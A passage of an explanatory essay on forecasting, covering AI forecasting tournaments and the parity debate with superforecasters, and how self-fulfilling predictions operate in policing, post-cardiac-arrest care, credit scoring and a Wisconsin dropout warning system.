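The contest also tested life2vec's approach. One team adapted life2vec itself, and another trained a large language model on lives written out as ordinary text. Both scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of the winning model, which used decision trees, an older and simpler method. Inexpert handling probably doesn't explain the lower scores, since Savcisens is among the contest's authors. The sample wasn't too small either, because the winning register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 people.

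Other recent results are mixed. MPIDR's *Individual-Level Mortality Predictions* (2026) reports that machine learning did not significantly improve on conventional statistics in predicting how long individuals live. *Large language models predict cognition and education* finds that predictions from essays by British children born in 1958 were about as good as or better than those from genetic data and expert assessment, though the researchers warn that the results may not hold for today's pupils. In *LifeSentence* (2026), a language model already trained on ordinary text gave competitive predictions after further training on a fairly small survey. This suggests that general knowledge can partly make up for a shortage of cases, though such a model also picks up prejudices from the text it was trained on.

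### Chance and missing data

Poor predictions could mean that lives are partly random, or that researchers lack the right data. Sivak and colleagues tried to measure the role of chance in births. They simulated people who had unchanging intentions and acted on them, leaving to chance only the month of conception, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. Even a model with all the relevant information about these people would fall short of a perfect F1 score of 1, reaching between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the registers, depending on how many births result from failed contraception.

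The best real models scored below these ceilings, so chance in reproduction alone can't account for all of their errors. Sivak and colleagues attribute the large remainder to the limits of current data and methods, or to other kinds of chance. An earlier summary of the contest, *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?* (Sivak and Stulp, 2026), suggested that the modest accuracy "may reflect the inherent unpredictability of life outcomes". The simulation gives that suggestion only limited support. It leaves out the luck involved in meeting a partner or losing a job, and including that luck would lower the ceiling. But it also treats differences in fertility between people of the same age as chance, and better medical data might predict some of those.

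The Challenge has the same limit. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that its scores don't show that lives are inherently unpredictable, because larger samples and more informative variables might still help. The scores do support the narrower claim that predictions from the data usually available are very likely to be poor overall, especially for young and marginalised people, and that simple models often do about as well as complex ones. This narrower claim matters more to courts, lenders and welfare agencies, because they have to work with that data.

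After his disappointment with the Challenge, Salganik kept looking for better methods. He helped start the project described in Princeton University's *The Book of Life*, which aims to write out everything on record about a person and have a language model continue the story. A more detailed book might include Lola's neighbour and more about Hennessey's mother. Bella's case is harder because, if her father was already ill when she was nine, a medical scan might have found it, but studies that predict children's grades do not scan their fathers.

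## Forecasting tournaments: how well AI predicts world events

The organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge could hold back the answers because nobody outside the study had seen them. The outcomes of public events are harder to hold back from a language model, because its training data may already include results such as who won last year's election. Instructing the model to ignore what it learned doesn't work well. If it can search for evidence, it may also find later news on web pages with old dates.

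A contest about events that have not happened yet avoids this problem, since no system can have memorised the answers or look them up. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, treat accurate forecasts in such contests as a sign of real ability rather than leaked data. The organisers only have to record each forecast and wait for the outcome. Few people act on contest forecasts, so the kind of feedback that raised the lender's default rate is also unlikely to explain a good score.

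The method is older than language models. As Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable forecasts from political experts in the 1980s and checked which came true. His 2005 book reported that the experts did barely better than random guessing. He later found a small group of people with real skill, whom he called superforecasters. Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the best-known forecasting contest for AI.

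### ForecastBench

Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) introduced that contest in *ForecastBench*. Every two weeks its organisers set 500 new yes/no questions. Software writes half of them, the dataset questions, from templates and public databases. These include whether the Philippines will have more riots in a coming month than in an average month of the past year, and whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a certain world record. The other half, the market questions, come from websites where people bet on events or publish estimates. These include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030 and whether fighting between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 military casualties. The two halves count equally.

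A group of superforecasters answered one round of questions in July 2024. At that stage they ranked first, and the public's median forecast ranked second, ahead of every AI model. By October 2025, according to Bastani and colleagues, the public had dropped to 22nd. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better).

In July 2026 the institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was the first identified system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

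A system that is "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters may still be less accurate. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a shortfall at least as large as Cassi's about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14–16%, which is weak evidence that the superforecasters are still better but does not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

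Harford explains the scale on which the organisers now publish their results. An oracle that gives 0% or 100% every time and is always right scores the maximum of 100, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 50. When he wrote in the autumn of 2026, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best AI forecasters 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61.

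The scale is a transformed Brier score:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A score of 68.9 therefore corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. Harford points out that a forecaster would get this score by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't. Such a forecaster would be badly underconfident. A calibrated forecaster who gave either 89% or 11% to every question would also score about 68.9, and would favor the wrong outcome on one question in nine. Users of these systems probably experience something closer to the second case.

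A score of 50 is also very easy to beat. In the contest that the forecasting website Metaculus ran in spring 2026, 67% of the yes/no questions turned out "no". Somebody who knew only this and answered 33% every time would have scored 53.

### Live opponents at Metaculus

Metaculus pits AI systems, which it calls bots, against ten professional forecasters chosen for their record on the site. Both answer new questions at about the same time. In the spring contest, Metaculus put 297 scored questions to the bots, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and gave 99 of them to the professionals. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, without seeing those forecasts.

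To choose a bot team, Metaculus ranks the bots on questions that the professionals were not given and takes the top ten. This way, a bot can't be selected for being lucky on the questions used to compare the two teams. Each team's forecast is usually the median of its members' forecasts. For a yes/no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

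Wilson (2026) gives the results so far in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column below translates each average into a single yes/no question on which the professionals gave 70% to the actual outcome:

| Contest | Bot team's score per question | Bots' equivalent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
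| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer's would occur about 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). But the professionals have never lost a contest, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer. In the spring, nine of the top ten individuals were professionals.

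A hundred questions are too few to settle a close race. The 95% confidence interval for the spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots might have been nearly five points worse or more than two points better. That range does exclude a gap as large as the one in 2025. The choice of bots also matters a great deal. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, so a customer who picks an AI forecaster at random should not expect the accuracy of the top ten.

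### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, published *Not So Fast* in reply to the July announcement. The company objected that ForecastBench compares steadily improving models with people who answered one set of questions in 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update. Superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and the company cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently outperformed individuals.

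The organisers accept part of this. The 2024 superforecasters and the newest systems answered none of the same questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. For dataset questions, the adjustment compares the two groups indirectly, through other forecasters who share questions with each. For market questions, the organisers subtract the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, so the organisers credit them with beating the market by 0.0173. This method is fair only if the market was about as hard to beat in 2024 as it is now. If markets have become more accurate since, the adjustment favours the humans.

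Much of the objection does not apply to the Metaculus contests, because their human opponents are live and can talk to one another. The result was also close to a tie. The institute promised a new round of superforecasts for ForecastBench in autumn 2026 but had apparently not published any results by early December.

Good Judgment's second objection is that the systems may be copying market prices, since many entrants see the current price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues had themselves reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

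*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested the 527 ForecastBench entrants with enough resolved market questions and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had seen, so they would have improved by copying it. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the index without the price, barely better than answering 50% to every question. With the price they scored 68.1, but submitting it unchanged would have scored about 70.9.

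No entrant demonstrably beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would pass an ordinary significance test if it were the only entrant tested. But of the 90 entrants that did not clearly lose to the price, only these two passed that threshold, about as many as luck alone would produce. Dominus replies that testing these two alone is legitimate because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is sound for the superforecasters, who were the contest's original benchmark, but weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for doing well on largely the same questions.

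Forecasters can legitimately use market prices, and the superforecasters saw them too. One wrote that the market price of 36% seemed about right. But a system that only repeats the price gives its user only what bettors already thought, which anyone can read for free. Vaticinus Research (2026), a company's research arm, found in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* that two years of larger models had not changed how little the models added, whereas the superforecasters added far more in their one round. This finding covers frontier models in general, so a specialised system such as Cassi's may still add something.

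Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI system with the market on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The system matched the market. According to the explanation it generated for one forecast, it had relied heavily on market trackers. Superforecasters, by contrast, kept their forecast of a September 2025 cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low nineties, and the cut came. This is a good example of human judgement adding information to a market price, but Good Judgment chose it from its own record.

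The last objection is that many questions are easy. Whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record is classed as a market question, but a climate database goes a long way towards answering it. Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so their answers already seemed nearly certain. The difficulty adjustment stops an entrant from gaining much by answering easy questions, and Dominus found that the mix of questions in the 2024 round hardly affected the superforecasters' margin. But the adjustment can't measure performance on hard questions that weren't asked. Good Judgment's clients ask it about new geopolitical situations with little data, and neither contest shows how AI systems would do on a large set of those.

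Published scores also change for reasons unrelated to skill. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, though they had made their forecasts two years earlier. It fell because the organisers add the average difficulty of all the market questions back into the index, and the questions had become harder. Harford's 68.9 and 68.8 are therefore useful for comparing humans and machines on one date but not for tracking either over time.

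Despite these objections, opinion has shifted in favour of AI forecasting. In 2025, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). He had thought that machines lacked the judgement people gain from life experience, but now thinks that people often use judgement because proper analysis would take too long. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

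### What a tie with superforecasters is worth

The two contests show that the best AI forecasters do much better than chance and better than the public, and that professionals competing live no longer have a clear lead over them. Their records are also public, unlike those of seers.

The record is also far from foreknowledge. At a Brier score of about 0.097, the systems' error is roughly three-fifths lower than that of someone who always answers 50%. Matching superforecasters means matching people who are often unsure and sometimes wrong. Users also can't tell from the overall score which of today's forecasts will fail.

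Nobody knows how much of the remaining error is avoidable. Superforecasters are a reference point, not an upper limit, as the institute says, so machines may yet outperform them by a wide margin. The contests cover public events, most of which resolve within months, so they don't measure how well the same systems would predict an individual life.

### "If" questions and "because" questions

People who make decisions usually need conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to crime if the government cuts police budgets. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), which draws on conversations with researchers at the institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the researchers tested them about a year earlier. The researchers expect gradual improvement but still think AI systems are worse at conditional questions than top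 superforecasters. They are preparing a better test.

A correct conditional forecast can also mislead. Alexander's example is an election in which voters angry about a bad economy choose the opposition. Suppose the economy has a 40% chance of being bad in election year. The opposition wins 90% of the time if it is bad and 40% of the time if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy stays bad the next year 70% of the time, and a good one turns bad 20% of the time. Then:

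- if the opposition wins, the chance of a bad economy the next year is 50%;
- if the government wins, the chance is 25%.

Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, but the example is set up so that the election has no effect on the economy. A voter who took the forecasts as advice would repeat the hospital's mistake with its radiotherapy patients, assuming that a choice causes the outcomes forecast to accompany it.

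The remedy is to ask separately about each state of the economy. If it is bad now, the chance that it will be bad next year is 70% whoever wins, and if it is good now, the chance is 20%, so the winner's apparent effect disappears. Ten such yes/no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people, but a machine can forecast them all. At least one company does something like this. The method depends on someone listing the right conditions, and no study yet shows how well it works.

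Forecasts of a decision's effects are hard to test because no one can observe what would have happened had the decision been different. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, which gives them the true effect to compare with the forecast. A game is simpler than a country, so a system's absolute accuracy there means little. How much worse it does on causal questions than on ordinary ones may be more informative.

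### Forecasting AI itself

In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000, and only one had been solved by that summer. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved another, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Claude to find a proof of a third, the Riemann hypothesis, and published millions of lines of computer-checkable code for it, according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis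 Using Claude* (2026).

A surprise counts against a forecaster but doesn't prove they forecast badly, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. If a reader trusted two forecasters equally, and one gave an event a 5% chance while the other gave it 50%, the reader should trust the second ten times as much as the first after the event happens.

The 5% forecast also fits a pattern of underestimating AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. In a survey from December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd himself gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He also forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very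 hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, more than most forecasters expected. It reached 94% by September.

Most of these misses have the same cause, a fast trend in AI, so they are closer to one big mistake than to many independent ones. Other forecasts overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked their own detailed scenario of very rapid progress, *AI 2027*, and found that the measurable parts had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

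Some forecasts of AI progress did well. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extended the linear trend in models' past scores and projected parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2026. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute later projected parity in June for dataset questions and in August for market questions. It reported that models reached parity in May and July, respectively. Its projections from many small improvements were off by about a month, while the experts' estimate for a single major discovery was off by nearly thirty years.

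### Popper on the growth of knowledge

Karl Popper had a general reason to expect trouble with discoveries. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against the idea that history follows laws that would let us foretell it:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

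The argument depends mainly on its second step, which rests on a point Véliz endorses, that predicting a discovery in full amounts to making it. Popper explicitly applied this to machines, holding that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A society of predictors faces the same limit when it tries to predict its own future knowledge.

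Popper's argument is sound about the content of a discovery, but it doesn't rule out foreseeing that a discovery will come, or roughly when. In the summer of 2026 forecasters knew what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would establish, and they could estimate the probability of a proof without having any part of it. Someone at OpenAI watching the agents in the last of their 88 hours could have given the Navier–Stokes result a probability much higher than 5%. The low forecast was therefore a misjudgement of the kind Tetlock studied, and Popper's argument did not make it inevitable.

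To judge how soon a problem will be solved, a forecaster needs some idea of how many steps remain and how hard they are. People usually learn this by taking the steps. Past rates of progress can substitute for this knowledge when progress comes from many small discoveries, as with ForecastBench scores, but they are a poor substitute when it depends on a single discovery.

The third step claims more than the first two support. Popper himself accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. An election three months away or next month's petrol price seldom depends on a discovery that nobody has made, and machines now match professionals on these questions. Forecasts over decades are more likely to depend on such discoveries. The AI systems that gave about 7% and 9% to halving the rate of colds by 2040 were estimating, in effect, whether somebody would find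 a way to do it. No tournament has tested such forecasts over fourteen years, and none could report results before 2040.

### Making a forecast and receiving one

Harford would have another worry even if AI forecasts were perfect. He thinks forecasting is often valuable for the work it takes as well as for the resulting number. A student who has an AI write an essay may hand in something excellent, but misses the thinking that drafting and redrafting require. Similarly, a good planning exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to consider several possible futures in a structured way, and they no longer have to do that thinking if an AI produces the futures for them.

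Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found some evidence that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Harford thinks this is because good forecasting requires an open mind. A subscriber who only reads forecasts does not get that practice in keeping an open mind.

The argument also applies to human forecasters, since a ministry that buys its forecasts from superforecasters skips the work of forecasting. It is strongest where people would otherwise have made the forecasts themselves, which is rarely true of the thousands of small questions on which nobody would convene a panel.

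De Neufville sees the same gap but is more hopeful about AI. He thinks decision-makers have never known what to do with the probability of a single outcome, because they also need to know why it is likely and what would change it. Bringing people together to explore the alternatives usually costs too much and takes too long. An official could ask an AI twenty such questions in an afternoon, and would then be doing some of the work Harford wants to preserve.

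## Records of deployed systems: whether forecasts fulfil themselves

Police forces, hospitals, lenders and schools act on their forecasts every day, whereas few people act on the forecasts in a tournament. Acting on a forecast can in principle bring about what it predicts, as when the lender raised its own default rate. Only field records can show how often that happens.

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, break the process into four steps, which they illustrate with policing:

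1. Somebody treats a prediction as credible. A police captain accepts a computer's map of tomorrow's crime hotspots.
2. They use it. The captain sends extra patrols to the hotspots.
3. The thing predicted is sensitive to that use. More officers in an area notice more crime.
4. The predicted outcome follows for that reason. The hotspots show high crime figures.

The captain may accept the map for reasons that have little to do with evidence. King and Mertens list several, such as the predictor's reputation, other people's reliance on it, or a procedure that requires its use. Someone who accepts a forecast for reasons like these is treating it as an oracle.

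The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His best-known example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. King and Mertens drop the requirement that the prediction start out false. On their account, a prediction fulfils itself if its use produced the outcome, even if the outcome would have happened anyway. Nobody has to announce the prediction either, since a lender can act on a score that the borrower never sees.

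This gives them three cases to distinguish. Suppose a teacher reads a prediction that a pupil will do well:

| Type | What happens | Without the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative | The teacher sets harder work, and the pupil rises to it and does well | The pupil would have done badly |
| Operative | The same | The pupil would have found another motive and done well anyway |
| Self-securing | The teacher is ready to mark generously, but the work is excellent and needs no generosity | The pupil would have done well in exactly the same way |

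Only the transformative and operative predictions fulfil themselves. In the self-securing case, the teacher's bias would have guaranteed a good mark, but the student earned one without it.

King and Mertens also distinguish changing the outcome from changing how people measure it. A teacher who sets harder work may improve what the pupil knows, while generous marking improves only the mark. Similarly, officers on extra patrols may drive thieves away or simply record thefts that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

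### Errors without error signals

A forecast that fulfils itself looks correct, so nobody has a reason to investigate it. King and Mertens call the resulting hidden faults "errors without error signals". They imagine police captains who receive maps of predicted crime hotspots from the same program for a month, unaware that a bug has made the maps almost random. One sends extra patrols to the hotspots. Her officers record more crime there, and she ends the month trusting the program more. Another uses the maps only to share out the hard shifts fairly, without changing how many officers patrol each area. She finds ordinary levels of crime in the hotspots, so she asks the analysts what went wrong. A third sends officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress. Her officers record little crime there, and she too learns that something is wrong.

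The captain who used the forecasts most learned the least about them. Checking them against outcomes was misleading in her case, although it is normally good practice and may be the only check available for a model that nobody fully understands.

It is also hard to hold anyone responsible. If asked to justify the high crime figures, the analysts can say they only predicted them, and the captain can say she only responded to a prediction. Both treat the crime rate as something they don't influence. King and Mertens call this a process mistake, and they think firms make it more likely when they separate model builders from the managers who use the models.

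### Policing

Suppose two districts each have 100 thefts a month, of which residents report about 20. An extra patrol finds another ten wherever it goes. In January, district A has 21 reports and district B has 20, so the program predicts that A will be worse in February, and the captain sends the patrol there. A now records about 30 thefts and B about 20. The prediction has come true, so the program repeats it for March. The districts differ only in where the patrol goes, but the patrol will probably never move. Danielle Ensign and colleagues, whom King and Mertens quote, call this a runaway feedback loop.

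The best-known evidence that forecasts fulfil themselves comes from a simulation. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed drug-crime records from Oakland, California, into the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial policing program. They found that it would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. Nobody patrolled Oakland using these predictions, so the study shows that the data could start a feedback loop but doesn't measure one. Drug offences are also an extreme case, because they rarely have a victim who calls the police, so the records depend heavily on where officers look.

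Experiments with real patrols give some evidence that forecasts can also defeat themselves. Mohler (2015) reports randomised trials of a forecasting method adapted from the study of earthquake aftershocks. The method predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a dedicated analyst did. Patrols that followed its forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, whereas patrols that followed the analyst's predictions had no significant effect. If that is right, the forecasts were partly self-defeating, because officers prevented some of the predicted crime.

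Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, checked arrest records from the Los Angeles experiments for racial bias. Each racial or ethnic group's share of arrests did not differ significantly between patrols sent by the algorithm and patrols sent by analysts. This is evidence against the claim that the algorithm made racial bias in arrests worse. It can't show that the arrests were fair, because a bias shared by the analysts and the algorithm would not show up in the comparison. Mohler and Brantingham were founders of PredPol, and the companies that sell these programs had not released their raw data for others to check.

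In 2013 Chicago's police drew up a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people whom a model ranked as most at risk of involvement in gun violence. They gave the names to local commanders, who were supposed to intervene to prevent the violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for RAND, a research organisation, in *Predictions Put Into Practice*. They matched people on the list with similar people who were not, and separately compared the city's homicides with the earlier trend.

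People on the list were neither more nor less likely than their matches to become victims of a shooting or homicide, and the city's homicide figures showed no effect either. But people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to look for suspects.

This is the clearest sign in the policing records that a forecast fulfilled itself, probably through the way the outcome was measured. Gunshot victims usually reach a hospital whether or not the police have a list, so a list can hardly distort the count of victims, but arrests depend on whom officers suspect. The evidence isn't conclusive, because matching can only account for recorded facts, and the people on the list may really have fired more shots. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil complains in mathbabe's *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't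 protect people or deter crime* (2016) that the police had boasted of the list's accuracy partly because many of the people they arrested were on it. If officers were using the list to choose suspects, those arrests didn't show that it was accurate.

### Patients who die after a bad prognosis

Doctors who treat someone in a coma after a cardiac arrest have to predict whether the patient will wake up. If they expect a very bad outcome, they and the family often decide to withdraw life support, and the patient nearly always dies. *Burying our mistakes* reports that up to 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment.

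King and Mertens point out that nobody here need be making a process mistake. Everyone knows that withdrawing a ventilator affects whether the patient lives, and they do it to spare the patient something worse. But the death can't show whether the prognosis was right. The forecasters in these studies are doctors, but if a model were trained on their records, every such death would count as confirmation that the patient had been beyond help.

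*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) shows how much limiting treatment can hide about patients' chances of recovery. At one American centre, 2,391 patients were comatose after a cardiac arrest, and 620 of them (26%) woke up and left hospital. Another 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or of organ failure or a further arrest, when doctors may already have been limiting treatment. If none of these 1,431 could have recovered, the share of all patients who could have was 26%. If all of them could have, it was 86%. The hospital's records alone can't narrow that range.

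The researchers asked 38 specialists to review the 1,431 cases in groups of three or four. Each specialist estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital if treatment had continued. The study's headline figure is that at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more in 913 cases (64%). This is less alarming than it sounds, because every specialist in the group put the chance at 1% or more in only 227 cases, and at 10% or more in only 18. In 1,228 cases (86%), every specialist in the group put it below 10%.

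These estimates are still forecasts, and no outcome exists to check them against. The specialists did well on 30 patients who had recovered, giving each at least a 25% chance of recovery. But they knew that the other patients had died, and most of the specialists had learned to judge such cases in hospitals where withdrawing treatment hides mistakes.

Another way to find out what would have happened is to look where doctors rarely withdraw treatment. Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, took 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn life support more than three days after the cardiac arrest, because they expected severe brain damage. The researchers matched them with similar patients in South Korea and Italy, in groups where doctors had continued treatment. European guidelines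 list warning signs of a poor outcome, such as no response in the brain to stimulation of a nerve, and advise doctors to predict one only if a patient has at least two. The results depended heavily on that rule:

| Patients who could live independently after six months | Treatment withdrawn | Treatment continued |
|---|---|---|
| At least two warning signs, Korean matches | 0 of 133 | 0 of 133 |
| At least two warning signs, Italian matches | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 |
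| All patients, Korean matches | 1 of 298 | 55 of 298 |
| All patients, Italian matches | 0 of 166 | 43 of 166 |

For patients with two warning signs, whether the forecast was operative or transformative in King and Mertens's sense depends on how the outcome was worded. The forecast that they would never live independently was right and would have been right even with continued treatment, so it was operative. But about 23% of them would probably have survived with severe disability if treatment had continued, so a forecast of death would have been transformative for some patients.

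After adjusting for differences between the groups, Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that 17–18% of the patients whose treatment doctors withdrew would have recovered well if treatment had continued. Their abstract applies this figure to patients with an uncertain prognosis, but the calculation also includes the 303 patients with two warning signs. If none of those 303 would have recovered well, the 88 expected recoveries would all be among the remaining 190 or so patients, which is nearly half of them. This rough figure suggests that many of the forecasts for those remaining patients caused the poor outcomes they predicted.

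The estimate assumes that the matched patients were alike. A doctor may have noticed a bad sign that nobody recorded, in which case the withdrawn patients would have been sicker than their matches. The groups also came from different countries and kinds of study. The researchers found Korean matches for only 60% of the patients and Italian matches for 33%.

Withdrawing treatment earlier may carry a greater risk. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, describes an international registry in which researchers matched 459 patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment within three days with 1,162 whose doctors had not. Of the 1,162, 43% survived with good brain function.

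Similar results exist for severe head injuries. Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, matched 80 of 90 American patients who had died after doctors withdrew treatment with patients who had been about as likely to have it withdrawn but whose treatment continued. Of the 56 matches followed for six months, 31 died. More than 30% of the survivors, or roughly one in seven of the 56, regained at least partial independence. Doctors who predicted death for the whole group would have been right more often than not, and most of their errors would not have shown in the records.

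Mass General Brigham's *Study Reveals Patients with Brain Injuries Who Died After Withdrawal* (2024), the hospital group's announcement of the study, describes a cycle in which doctors expect poor outcomes because past data show them, withdraw treatment, and so add more poor outcomes to the data. The lender's retraining loop works the same way, except that software makes the predictions.

### Credit scoring

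In 2014 the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale made the best-known allegation that credit scores fulfil themselves. In a passage that King and Mertens quote, they argue that scores can create "the financial distress they claim merely to indicate". A low score raises the price of loans and may also raise the price of insurance or lose someone a job, all of which make insolvency more likely. Véliz makes much the same charge.

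Forecasts can plausibly fulfil themselves, but writers often cite this effect without measuring it. Fybish and Susnjak, for example, open their review with it but give no figure for how often it happens. A lender's own records can't supply that figure, because they would show high-risk borrowers paying more and defaulting more whether the score caused the defaults or only predicted them. The records also leave out applicants the lender refused, though a refusal may push them into worse debts elsewhere.

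Economists have measured parts of the mechanism by finding cases in which the price of credit, or the information about a borrower, changed for reasons unrelated to risk. *Observing Unobservables* (2009), by Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, describes an experiment in which a South African lender mailed about 58,000 loan offers at randomly chosen interest rates. Some people who accepted then unexpectedly received a lower rate, and some learned that they would get cheap loans in future if they repaid on time. Borrowers who had accepted the same offer should have been equally risky on average, so any difference in repayment had to come from the terms. By a rough calculation, 13–21% of defaults came from borrowers' responses to their terms. That figure includes the effect of offering cheaper future loans as well as the effect of current interest rates, so the share due to high interest alone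 is smaller.

Studies disagree on whether a bad credit record reduces employment. *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Marieke Bos, Emily Breza and Andres Liberman, 2018) uses a change in how long Swedish credit bureaus reported past defaults, and finds that an extra year with a default on record reduced employment by about three percentage points. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Will Dobbie and colleagues, 2020) uses an American rule that removes one kind of bankruptcy from credit reports after seven years and another after ten. When the record disappeared, people's credit scores rose and they borrowed more, but their employment and earnings hardly changed.

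Citron and Pasquale's mechanism is partly real, and its strength varies by country and outcome. None of these studies estimates how much of a particular lender's default rate its own score causes.

### A warning system in Wisconsin schools

Some institutions forecast bad outcomes so that they can try to prevent them, which would make the forecasts wrong. A hospital, for example, may predict which patients will soon be readmitted and give them extra care after discharge to keep them at home. Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System for the same purpose from 2012 to 2023. The system used over 40 facts about each pupil in the middle grades, such as test scores, absences, race and family income, to estimate the chance that they would finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023)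 evaluated it with the records of about 215,000 pupils.

The system sorted pupils well:

| Label at about age 13 | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 83% | 97% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| High risk | 11% | just under 70% |

Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks pupils by risk, was 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. That is better than most of the figures for COMPAS. But about seven in ten of the pupils with the worst label, "high risk", graduated on time, so a teacher who took the label to mean "will drop out" would usually have been wrong.

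The system applied a fixed cut-off to a continuous score, and the department advised schools to attend to pupils in the high-risk group at once and to the others later. To find out whether the high-risk label affected graduation, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off. These pupils were almost identical in other ways, so which of them got the label was practically random. If those just inside the high-risk group graduated at a higher rate than those just outside it, the label had probably helped them.

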